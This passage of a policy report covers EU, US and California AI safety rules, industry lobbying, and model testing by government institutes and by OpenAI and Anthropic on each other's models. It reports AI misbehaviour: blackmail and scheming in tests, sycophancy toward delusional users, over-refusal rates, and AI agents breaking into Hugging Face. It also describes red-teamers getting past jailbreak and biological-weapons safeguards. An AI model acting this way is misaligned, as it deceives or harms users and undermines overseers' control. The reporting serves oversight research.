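The third draft moved discrimination to the optional group and left four mandatory risks: cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control (which now included automated AI research). Providers had to assess any other risk only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. The chairs explained that they considered some of the dropped risks serious, but thought other parts of the AI Act and other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation, dealt with them better. This reason did not depend on the companies' request.

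The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the final text, keeps the same four mandatory risks but strengthens the rules on the others. A provider must now compile a list of possible risks of five types, including risks to fundamental rights, drawing on examples such as discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material. It must then decide which are systemic and describe this process in its report to the AI Office. The chairs also expanded the list of model capabilities that can be a source of systemic risk to include those that could cause persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights.

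Civil society therefore recovered some of what it had lost. However, a risk still counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities. Older and weaker models can also rank job applicants unfairly, so a provider could argue that discrimination in hiring does not qualify. The chairs expected other laws to cover such cases, but the EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems such as hiring tools until December 2027.

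### Outside assessors

The Act does not say in detail when a company must let outsiders test its model, so the drafters had to decide. A representative of a non-profit told the investigators that industry had resisted outside evaluation, though much less than it resisted the copyright rules. The chairs' notes list the objections to the second draft but attribute them only to "stakeholders". Some objections clearly favoured companies: there were too few qualified assessors, assessors might not protect trade secrets, and reporting every outside assessment would create needless paperwork. Other stakeholders wanted more detail on assessors' expertise, access and time, which would help the assessors as much as the companies. The notes do not record a separate civil society position.

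The third draft required an outside assessment before release, but companies had until November 2025 to find an assessor and could reject one who would not protect confidential information. They did not need an assessor for a model derived from another that had already passed the code's process. A company that could not find a qualified assessor had to account for the resulting uncertainty when judging whether the risk was acceptable.

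The final text drops the grace period but keeps this last exception. Before relying on it, a company must search early for assessors, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, up from the two weeks suggested in the third draft. Assessors must not depend on the company financially. The chairs suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

A company can also skip the outside assessment of a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. This mostly exempts the models that need testing least, because a model that is much more capable than its predecessors would fail the benchmark condition. But benchmarks often miss important abilities, and the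 company makes the comparison itself.

After release, companies must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The final text also requires access to the model's written reasoning, where it exists, which the third draft did not. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. They can delay publication of the evaluators' findings for up to 30 business days, about six weeks, and for longer in exceptional cases. The third draft had allowed 30 calendar days.

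### Incident reports and their deadlines

Participants broadly agreed that companies should report serious incidents, and they asked for clearer, tiered deadlines. Some also objected to a passage in the second draft that told providers to concentrate on incidents that were easier to identify. This was a loophole, because regulators are least likely to hear from anyone else about incidents that are hard to identify. The chairs replaced the passage with rules adapted from the Act's provisions on high-risk systems.

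The two versions set these deadlines for a first report to the AI Office:

| Harm involving the model | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Grave injury that is not fatal | 10 days | 15 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

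The final text is stricter than the third draft in requiring a report when a link between a model and a breach or an infrastructure failure is reasonably likely; the third draft did not mention suspected links. It is looser about the five-day deadline for breaches, which originally began when the company learned of the incident and now begins when it learns that its model was involved. A company could know about an intrusion for weeks before connecting it to its own model. The deadlines limit how long a company may keep a discovery to itself, but not how long it may take to detect a problem. An attack by a company's own agents, like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026, appears to fall under the five-day deadline.

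The first report covers the dates, the harm, the model and the events that led to the incident, as far as the company knows them. The company can submit its analysis of the causes later, with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. This schedule addresses much of the Frontier Model Forum's concern about short deadlines.

A near miss does not trigger any of these deadlines. If it seriously undermines the company's argument that a model's risks are acceptable, the company must update its report on that model "within a reasonable amount of time" and send the update to the AI Office within five business days. The AI Office can therefore learn of a near miss only after the company has judged it important. Companies must keep their records for five years, up from 12 months in the second draft, which commenters thought too short, and 36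 months in the third. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the criteria for reporting a serious incident are still unclear, which leaves companies some discretion.

### Which changes companies caused

The clearest evidence of company influence is the removal of a self-assessment requirement, because the drafters named the companies' objection as a reason for it. The second draft required companies to assess whether they were adhering to their own safety frameworks. The chairs wrote that many stakeholders, "in particular providers", thought this created work without enough benefit, and they removed the assessment to address the concern. The final text restored much of this requirement. At least once a year, companies must assess their adherence to the framework, including any cases in which they did not follow it and why.

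The third draft also replaced the fixed six-month cycle for re-evaluating models with re-evaluation triggered by events. The final text requires an updated report every six months on each company's most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. The final chapter has no notes like those in the third draft, so the chairs' reasons for restoring these duties are harder to establish. A comparison that stopped at the third draft, as the April 2025 investigation had to, would overstate how much companies won.

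The evidence on discrimination is weaker. The third draft gave Google and Microsoft what they had requested. Their request could have reached the chairs through the member states that received the lobby papers, because the chairs met those states' representatives. Companies were also applying political pressure. In February 2025, a week after Meta and Google criticised the code, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that it would not create "any extra burden". But the Act's definition of systemic risk gave the chairs a legal reason to narrow the list, and the second draft had already divided risks into two groups. The lobbying probably made the change easier, but nobody has shown that the chairs would have kept discrimination on the list without the lobbying.

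Companies also had leverage that they lack in consultations on binding rules, because the code would achieve little if they refused to sign it. A civil society representative told the investigators that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures. The pressure was probably greatest on copyright, where the third draft replaced a duty to check other people's datasets for infringement with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information about them.

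The final code protects employees who report risks less explicitly than the third draft did. Some civil society groups and small companies wanted the code to refer to the EU's whistleblower law. The third draft included a commitment not to retaliate against workers who inform the AI Office about systemic risks. The final text mentions this only as an example of a healthy risk culture, although the whistleblower law still applies. Former employees gave early warnings about Stanford's fraud, which suggests that this commitment was a poor one to weaken.

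### Who signed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha committed to the code, according to *Second Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Released, Reflecting Stakeholder Feedback*, a page by the AI auditing company BABL AI. Amazon and Microsoft also signed. Google had earlier cast doubt on whether it would take part.

Meta refused to sign the code. In a lobby paper on the second draft, it had complained of "regulatory overreach", and its chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes. In July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the final code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta was the only member of the Frontier Model Forum that signed no part of the code.

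The legal duties apply to Meta and xAI whether or not they signed. The AI Office's powers to enforce them began in August 2026 for new models and will extend to older ones in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Companies send the AI Office their full frameworks and model reports, but need to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. The code does not require anyone to publish incident reports. Outsiders therefore have no routine way to check whether companies meet the deadlines, and will depend on what the AI Office chooses to disclose.

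### What the consultation found early

Comments on the drafts exposed many faults in the rules, often within three months of publication. The second draft would have made companies monitor models after withdrawing them, which is hardly possible for models that anyone can download. It also required companies to define their risk levels on a comparable scale, while allowing each to define them in its own way. Commenters pointed out that companies can forecast a dangerous capability more easily than its consequences, such as widespread economic damage, and that they cannot always test a model without its safeguards, because some are built in during training. The chairs changed all of these provisions before any company had to follow them.

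Companies were well placed to notice such problems, and some of the comments probably came from them. The chairs' notes rarely identify who made a comment, so outsiders cannot count how many faults companies found first. The notes show that participants objected to rules that were too weak as well as too strict, as with the passage on easily identified incidents and the 12 months of record-keeping. A company would have had little reason to raise either point. If the Commission published each comment with the drafters' response, as Peru's regulators do, outsiders could see who noticed each problem.

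The comments were less important in identifying the main dangers. The first draft, in November 2024, already listed cyberattacks and loss of control, about 20 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Independent experts wrote that draft after receiving the 427 submissions and meeting the providers, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Outside experts and campaigners had to argue much harder over discrimination, and they won only a duty to consider it.

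AI agents may expose further gaps in the code. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) credit the code with requiring extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks, which the Act hardly addresses. They also warn that leaving so much to providers' discretion could weaken the constraints on agents, and that regulators who check only occasionally are poorly equipped to oversee systems that act continuously. In the third draft, the chairs recommended that the AI Office review the code at least every two years, with a separate procedure for emergency updates.

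## Company promises and lobbying in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so its frontier developers made promises before they had legal duties. On July 21, 2023, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues took effect.

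### The 2023 commitments

Three of the promises directly concern finding problems early. Companies would test their models by attacking them, known as red-teaming, and bring in outside experts for major releases. They would work toward sharing information, including about attempts to get past safeguards. They would also offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who reported weaknesses.

Each company also promised to create or join a forum for developing and adopting shared safety standards. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) and the copy of the July text in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* both give NIST's risk framework as an example of such a standard. Four of the first seven signatories launched the Frontier Model Forum within days. A separate promise on labelling AI-generated images and sound included working with standards bodies on a technical method.

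The wording made these promises hard to break. A company that had promised to "work toward" sharing information could say it was still working on it. According to an Associated Press report carried by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it did not apply to a developer that only matched GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

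### The audit of August 2025

Two years later, four researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford tried to establish whether the companies had kept their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scores all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, dated up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

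The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. The promises that bear on early detection did no better than the average:

| Promise | Result across the 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Information sharing, overall | 53% |
| Belongs to a forum or similar mechanism | 16 companies |
| Shares more with other companies than it publishes | 9 companies |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 companies |
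| Shares non-public information with government | 2 companies |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws, overall | 34% |
| Red-teaming, overall | 35% |
| Red-teaming that covers every risk listed in the promise | 2 companies |

All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium that NIST set up. The researchers found no evidence that any company used the consortium to share non-public information with the government. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing such information through agreements that let a government institute test their models.

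The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest overall scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other companies. This may be due more to their size and publicity than to the Forum, since they have large policy teams and publish a lot. Their information-sharing scores are probably too high. The researchers awarded the point for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks largely because of Forum membership, but the Forum's members did not sign their information-sharing agreement until March 2025, three months after the audit's cut-off date.

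Some companies claimed credit that the researchers did not give them. Meta counted publishing material on its models' abilities and limits as information sharing, although the public could already read it. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but did not say whether the programme covered its AI systems. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on outside reporting of flaws. This surprised the researchers, because a company that wants outsiders to report flaws has good reason to advertise its rewards.

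The researchers acknowledge that their audit measures only what outsiders can confirm. Apart from one promise about public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish evidence of what they did. A company that regularly warned officials in private would have scored zero for doing so. The audit also cannot show whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done the same anyway. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilment and require each company to report publicly on its progress, for example after six months.

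### NIST's framework and the consortium

NIST is part of the Commerce Department and cannot punish anyone for ignoring its advice. A law that took effect at the start of 2021 required it to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST asked for ideas in July 2021, published a concept paper in December and full drafts in March and August 2022, and released the finished AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations, including technology companies, trade associations, universities and civil society groups.

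The March 2022 draft of the framework sorted the qualities of trustworthy AI into three groups, with fairness, accountability and transparency under "guiding principles", apart from the technical qualities. The August draft combined them in one list of seven characteristics, so fairness no longer looked like an aspiration left to others. Governance moved from last to first among the framework's four functions, ahead of identifying, measuring and managing risks. The final version also replaced "bias is managed" with "harmful bias managed", which allows for harmless statistical bias.

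Unlike the European Commission with its code of practice, NIST posted the comments online under their senders' names, so outsiders can see who asked for what. It is still hard to tell which requests led to changes, because many organisations made similar points. Companies also had less reason to fight over the wording than they had in Brussels, because the framework was voluntary and let each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

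In February 2024 NIST launched the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, through which every company later earned its point in the audit. Its more than 200 members included Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with many smaller companies, universities and non-profits. Members signed research agreements with NIST and divided into working groups on subjects such as red-teaming, capability tests and labelling of AI-generated material. The consortium was meant to help the new AI Safety Institute write guidance and tests, and it had no duty to collect reports of incidents or flaws.

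The consortium's purpose changed with the new administration. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised research agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness, and that asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The administration could make these changes within months because no law had fixed the consortium's purpose. Companies did not cause the changes, but were left with one fewer channel for talking to officials about safety.

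### SB 1047 and its amendments

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill meant to replace company promises with legal duties for developers of the most expensive AI models. Its later versions covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, secure the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down. The bill would also have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

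The early versions of the bill would have allowed strong enforcement before anything went wrong. Developers would have had to certify their compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. California's attorney general could have sued a developer for breaking the rules even if nobody had been harmed.

Anthropic wrote to the legislature in July 2024 offering its support if lawmakers amended the bill. It argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so the state should not dictate them in advance. Companies should instead write their own plans and face liability if a catastrophe showed that a plan had been poor. Anthropic also wanted to drop the Frontier Model Division. Wiener said he had accepted a number of the company's proposals, and on August 15 the bill changed in four main ways:

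- The Frontier Model Division disappeared, leaving a smaller board to issue guidance and update the definition of the models covered.
- The attorney general could seek fines only after harm had occurred or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. Before that, the state could only ask a court to order the company to comply.
- Developers would make public statements about their safety practices, without the threat of a perjury charge.
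- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, a familiar legal test, where the earlier text had demanded "reasonable assurance".

Companies were right about some faults in the bill. Perjury is an odd penalty for an engineer's mistaken forecast, and "reasonable assurance" was a vague standard for a science with few settled tests. Restricting fines imposed before harm occurs is harder to defend as a correction, because it was a choice about who should bear the risk of a bad safety plan, and it left more of that risk with the public.

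The amendments did not weaken incident reporting. Developers still had 72 hours to report a safety incident, now to the attorney general. Safety incidents included theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a critical failure of safety controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. These counted if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt, so the state would have received reports of many near misses. The bill also required yearly outside audits from 2026.

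Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should set rules on national security risks and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a letter supporting the bill. Executives and safety researchers would have given different answers if asked what the industry knew about the risks.

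The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models proved equally dangerous. The rule did have this weakness, but the state could have fixed it. It is unknown how much the companies' lobbying influenced Newsom. Several members of Congress from his own party and some prominent academics had also asked him to veto the bill.

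### What SB 53 kept

Newsom asked a group of experts to propose another approach. The group's June 2025 report recommended more transparency, a system for reporting harmful events, and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener put versions of all three into SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill that September, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto. Most of its duties began in January 2026. The strictest apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

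SB 53 makes these companies publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Companies must also publish a report with each new frontier model, including how far they involved outside evaluators. Every three months, unless they agree another schedule, they send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This requirement is probably the law's most useful for early detection, since it covers systems the public has not yet seen.

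| | SB 1047 before August 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement before harm | Attorney general could sue over unsafe practices | Court orders; fines only for an imminent threat | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the company's own framework or missing a report |
| Who hears about incidents | Frontier Model Division | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services |
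| Normal deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Incidents without injury | Broadly covered | Covered if they raised the risk of critical harm | Mostly excluded |

Under SB 53 the attorney general can again seek fines before anyone is hurt, but only when a company fails to keep a promise, publish a document or make a report. The law does not generally ban releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, and it does not require a shutdown mechanism or an outside audit. A company can comply by writing a modest framework and following it. It can also revise the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law thus makes something like the 2023 commitments legally enforceable but lets companies choose much of what they promise.

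SB 53's concessions were larger on incident reporting. Its deadline is five times as long, except in emergencies. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. So a break-in by AI agents that injures nobody, like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, is not clearly reportable. Under the code of practice, European regulators would hear of a theft within five days.

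Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary of them, which the Frontier Model Forum does not do for the information its members share. Members of the public can also report incidents. SB 53 protects employees who warn about catastrophic dangers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. SB 1047 would also have protected contractors.

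### Backers and opponents in 2026

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53. The 2026 amendments cut the largest fine to $3 million and removed the ban. The law still sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office to oversee developers. It takes effect in January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the law, and both said they would prefer a national one.

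Other parts of the industry opposed state regulation altogether. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, funded Leading the Future, a political committee that started with more than $100 million in pledges. It announced that it would campaign against Alex Bores, the state legislator behind the RAISE Act, in his run for Congress. OpenAI could therefore support a law as a company while its president helped fund a campaign against the law's author. Meta set up its own political committees. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

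OpenAI's public position on AI regulation changed substantially between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, and in March 2025 it asked the federal government to shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. In September 2026, after its own agents had carried out break-ins, OpenAI's *AI policy window* stated that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". It called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, with common tests, independent assessment, and agreed points at which development should slow or stop. Later that month, OpenAI and five other companies signed a voluntary White House accord.

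OpenAI's change of position could be sincere, since its own controls had just failed. A national law would also benefit the company commercially if it replaced differing state rules. The details of its position will be better evidence than the announcement, especially whether it supports fines before harm occurs and reporting of near misses, the two provisions that California's second law cut back.

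### Two studies of capture

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count industry influence as capture only when it results in policy against the public interest. In January and February 2024, before the fight over SB 1047 peaked, they held 17 interviews with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, four of them European or British. None of the interviewees worked for a general-purpose AI developer at the time.

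The interviewers showed each expert a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The answers were:

| Channel | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, such as deciding which risks officials discuss | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics, mainly through funding and computing power | 10 |
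| Managing information, such as withholding facts about models | 9 |
| Status, when officials defer to famous executives or engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Interviewees identified donations and gifts as important at the time in only four interviews, and deliberate delay in only one, which concerned standards bodies. Most interviewees feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. Most also thought that companies had not yet captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

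The finding on information is the most relevant to early detection. One expert observed that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Another said companies select examples of responsible use to show that regulation is unnecessary. A former congressional staffer described companies that like to argue "in the technical weeds", where they know far more than officials do. Companies can also overload officials by submitting too much material, and one interviewee cited the large number of industry comments on NIST's framework. That is weak evidence of overload, since NIST asked for comments and had more than a year to read them.

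Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews can identify channels of influence but can't measure how much influence each one has. Experts mentioned agenda-setting 15 times and advocacy 13 times, but these counts don't show that either changed a law or that one works better than the other. The table of options may also have suggested answers. The experts were not chosen at random, and the study excluded current company employees, who know most about what companies intend.

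*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) used news reports instead. The researchers developed a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture in five categories and looked for them in 100 articles. They sampled 75 of these from Reuters coverage of three periods: the AI summit in the UK and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act (October 2023 to February 2024), the summit in South Korea (April to June 2024), and the summit in France (January to March 2025). They drew the other 25 at random from articles that colleagues had shared in a private discussion group.

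They counted 249 instances of the mechanisms, 170 in the Reuters articles and 79 in the others. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. The categories were:

| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Hyping technology, playing down risks, funding research |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding laws, contentious readings of them, retaliation |
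| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political contributions |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting standards in consortia, pressure on competitors |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials moving to companies or owning shares in them |

Influence on discourse and elusion of law came up most often. Half the articles (49) included an argument justifying such conduct, most commonly that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or is red tape (15).

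Birhane and colleagues counted 249 instances of conduct that could lead to a harmful outcome, whereas Wei and colleagues' definition of capture requires that outcome to occur. An executive who complains about unfair rules counts as an instance even if lawmakers ignore him. Influence on discourse has the most mechanisms, so coders had more chances to find it. The two people reading each article at first chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed the evidence until they agreed, which removes careless errors but doesn't show that another team would reach the same labels.

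News coverage also underrepresents lobbying, because reporters rarely see private meetings, whereas copyright lawsuits are public. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the discussion group but only 3% of those from Reuters, and it is surely much more common than 3% suggests. Birhane and colleagues say their study does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. The events they studied were all outside the United States, and their sample ends before SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so the study offers little evidence about either.

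Neither method can show whether company participation revealed a problem sooner, because Wei and colleagues deliberately left out influence that benefits the public, and Birhane and colleagues looked only for capture. Successive versions of a bill are better evidence on this because they show which provisions disappeared, but the meetings that led to a change usually leave no record.

### The case for industry expertise

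Wei and colleagues describe some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, particularly when it gives regulators technical knowledge and shows them what developers are doing. One interviewee thought companies sometimes pay for technical staff in government because badly designed rules also hurt business.

However, companies often combine expert advice with arguments that serve their own interests. The former congressional staffer recalled a hearing at which a cryptocurrency exchange sent experts who had worked on preventing cybercrime in government. They gave lawmakers a mix of "genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company. The staffer also thought that having more technical staff in congressional offices made extreme regulation less likely. Those staff may have learned their employers' views, or they may have understood which proposals would not work.

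Lawmakers without their own expertise cannot easily tell a company's technical corrections from its requests for weaker rules. With SB 1047, for example, the company that pointed out flaws in the perjury provision also asked for less enforcement before harm occurs, and the same amendments granted both requests. A legislature with its own engineers could have accepted the first and examined the second separately. Wei and colleagues recommend building this expertise in government and civil society, and they suggest fully funding NIST, whose staff could then check what companies tell them.

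## Tests of company models by government institutes and by a rival company

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small team at NIST formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, tests companies' models for national security risks instead of relying on the companies' descriptions. Britain's AISI does similar work. In 2025 CAISI found a serious flaw in an OpenAI product. Unusually for AI, there is a public record of who found it, roughly when, and how quickly the company fixed it.

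### What the agreements allow

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the American institute in 2024. The agreements gave it access to new models before and after public release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes them as voluntary and focused on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to reviews before release, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). AISI has its own voluntary agreements with the main developers.

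Testers under these agreements can see much more than customers can. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) list what the companies provided:

- versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed
- prototypes of new safeguards that were not yet in use
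- internal rules on which requests the models should refuse
- live information about how the safeguards were judging each request, which in OpenAI's case included the written reasoning of the models that monitor users

OpenAI also stopped its system from banning the testers' accounts. It points out that real attackers lack these advantages, so some of the failures AISI found would be much harder for attackers to find. Deep access helps testers find flaws early, but the number of flaws they find is a poor measure of how exposed the public is.

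The companies largely controlled what the public learned. On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of the institutes' findings. In their own announcements, NIST and the AI Security Institute referred readers to the companies' posts for details. CAISI published reports on some AI systems but has since stopped, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why.

### What the institutes found in 2025

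In July 2025 CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for a user on a computer and on websites. It found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. In some circumstances a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the agent's computer and impersonate the user on any website where they had logged in. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The public learned of the vulnerabilities on September 12.

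CAISI's staff at first thought the two flaws were useless to an attacker. After more work, they produced an attack that succeeded about half the time, so a shorter test could have ended with a reassuring report. CAISI had seen the product before its release, but OpenAI says CAISI attacked the released version later. The flaws were therefore probably in a product people were already using, and OpenAI's own testing had not caught them. OpenAI doesn't give the exact day of the discovery or say whether anyone else had found the flaws first.

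AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. From May to August 2025, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, its testers attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change its product, its policy enforcement and the training of its monitoring systems. By the end, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Its testers could still get past them, but only with sophisticated methods that set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

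Both institutes also tested several versions of the system Anthropic uses to detect and block jailbreaks, including versions that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic fixed some individually, but it redesigned the system after one finding because a narrow fix would have let through other attacks of the same kind. When Anthropic published its account, it was still using another finding to improve its safeguards. The account gives no dates for the discoveries or fixes, so Anthropic's speed can't be compared with OpenAI's one-day fix.

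In all these examples, the government's testers noticed the problem first and told the company before anyone else, which makes sense for a live vulnerability. But the companies wrote the only detailed accounts, and they had an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works. They could easily have left out a flaw they had decided not to fix. NIST did endorse the main claim, saying that CAISI's work had led to concrete security improvements.

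### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results on August 27. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already public, so the tests could not catch flaws before release. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models so the other could run its tests. They exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings.

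Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, looked mainly for harmful tendencies. A version of Claude played the user in simulated conversations based on 250 scenarios, and Claude Opus 4 scored the behaviour of the model under test. The scores were averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. Opus 4 usually could not see which model it was judging, but it was itself one of the models tested and may have scored answers like its own more favourably.

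OpenAI (2025) tested whether models put their developer's instructions above a user's, whether they resisted jailbreaks, how often they invented facts, and whether they schemed, such as by lying about their work or deliberately underperforming.

| Test | Run by | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily than the Claude models; o3 and Sonnet 4 were similarly cautious |
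| Refusing harmless requests | Anthropic | o3 did so in about 4% of conversations, Sonnet 4 in under 1% |
| Blackmail in a fictional scenario | Anthropic | o3 did so in 9% of runs, o4-mini in 1% |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Answering factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 answered far more, with more correct answers and more invented ones |
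| Scheming in 13 scenarios, each run 100 times | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates; the two companies' models differed little overall |

Some of the results were unflattering to the company that ran the test, which makes them more believable. Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better. It found sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, in every model except o3. The most worrying cases involved simulated users who seemed to be delusional. The models usually began by urging these users to get help but became encouraging after a few turns, and Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often. OpenAI found that the Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user resisted those instructions.

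Each company qualified its own criticisms of its rival, and neither report openly disputes the other. OpenAI's automatic grader gave the Claude models lower scores than o3 and o4-mini for resisting jailbreaks, but after reading many of the apparent failures, OpenAI's staff attributed most of the gap to the grader's mistakes. Anthropic ran most of its tests on software built for Claude, and it thought its own set-up was almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made errors in using tools in about 6% of conversations. It also had to alter the blackmail scenario for o3 and o4-mini, so their figures can't be compared with those of the other models. Both companies warned against ranking the models precisely, and Anthropic added that ChatGPT has extra instructions and filters that its tests bypassed.

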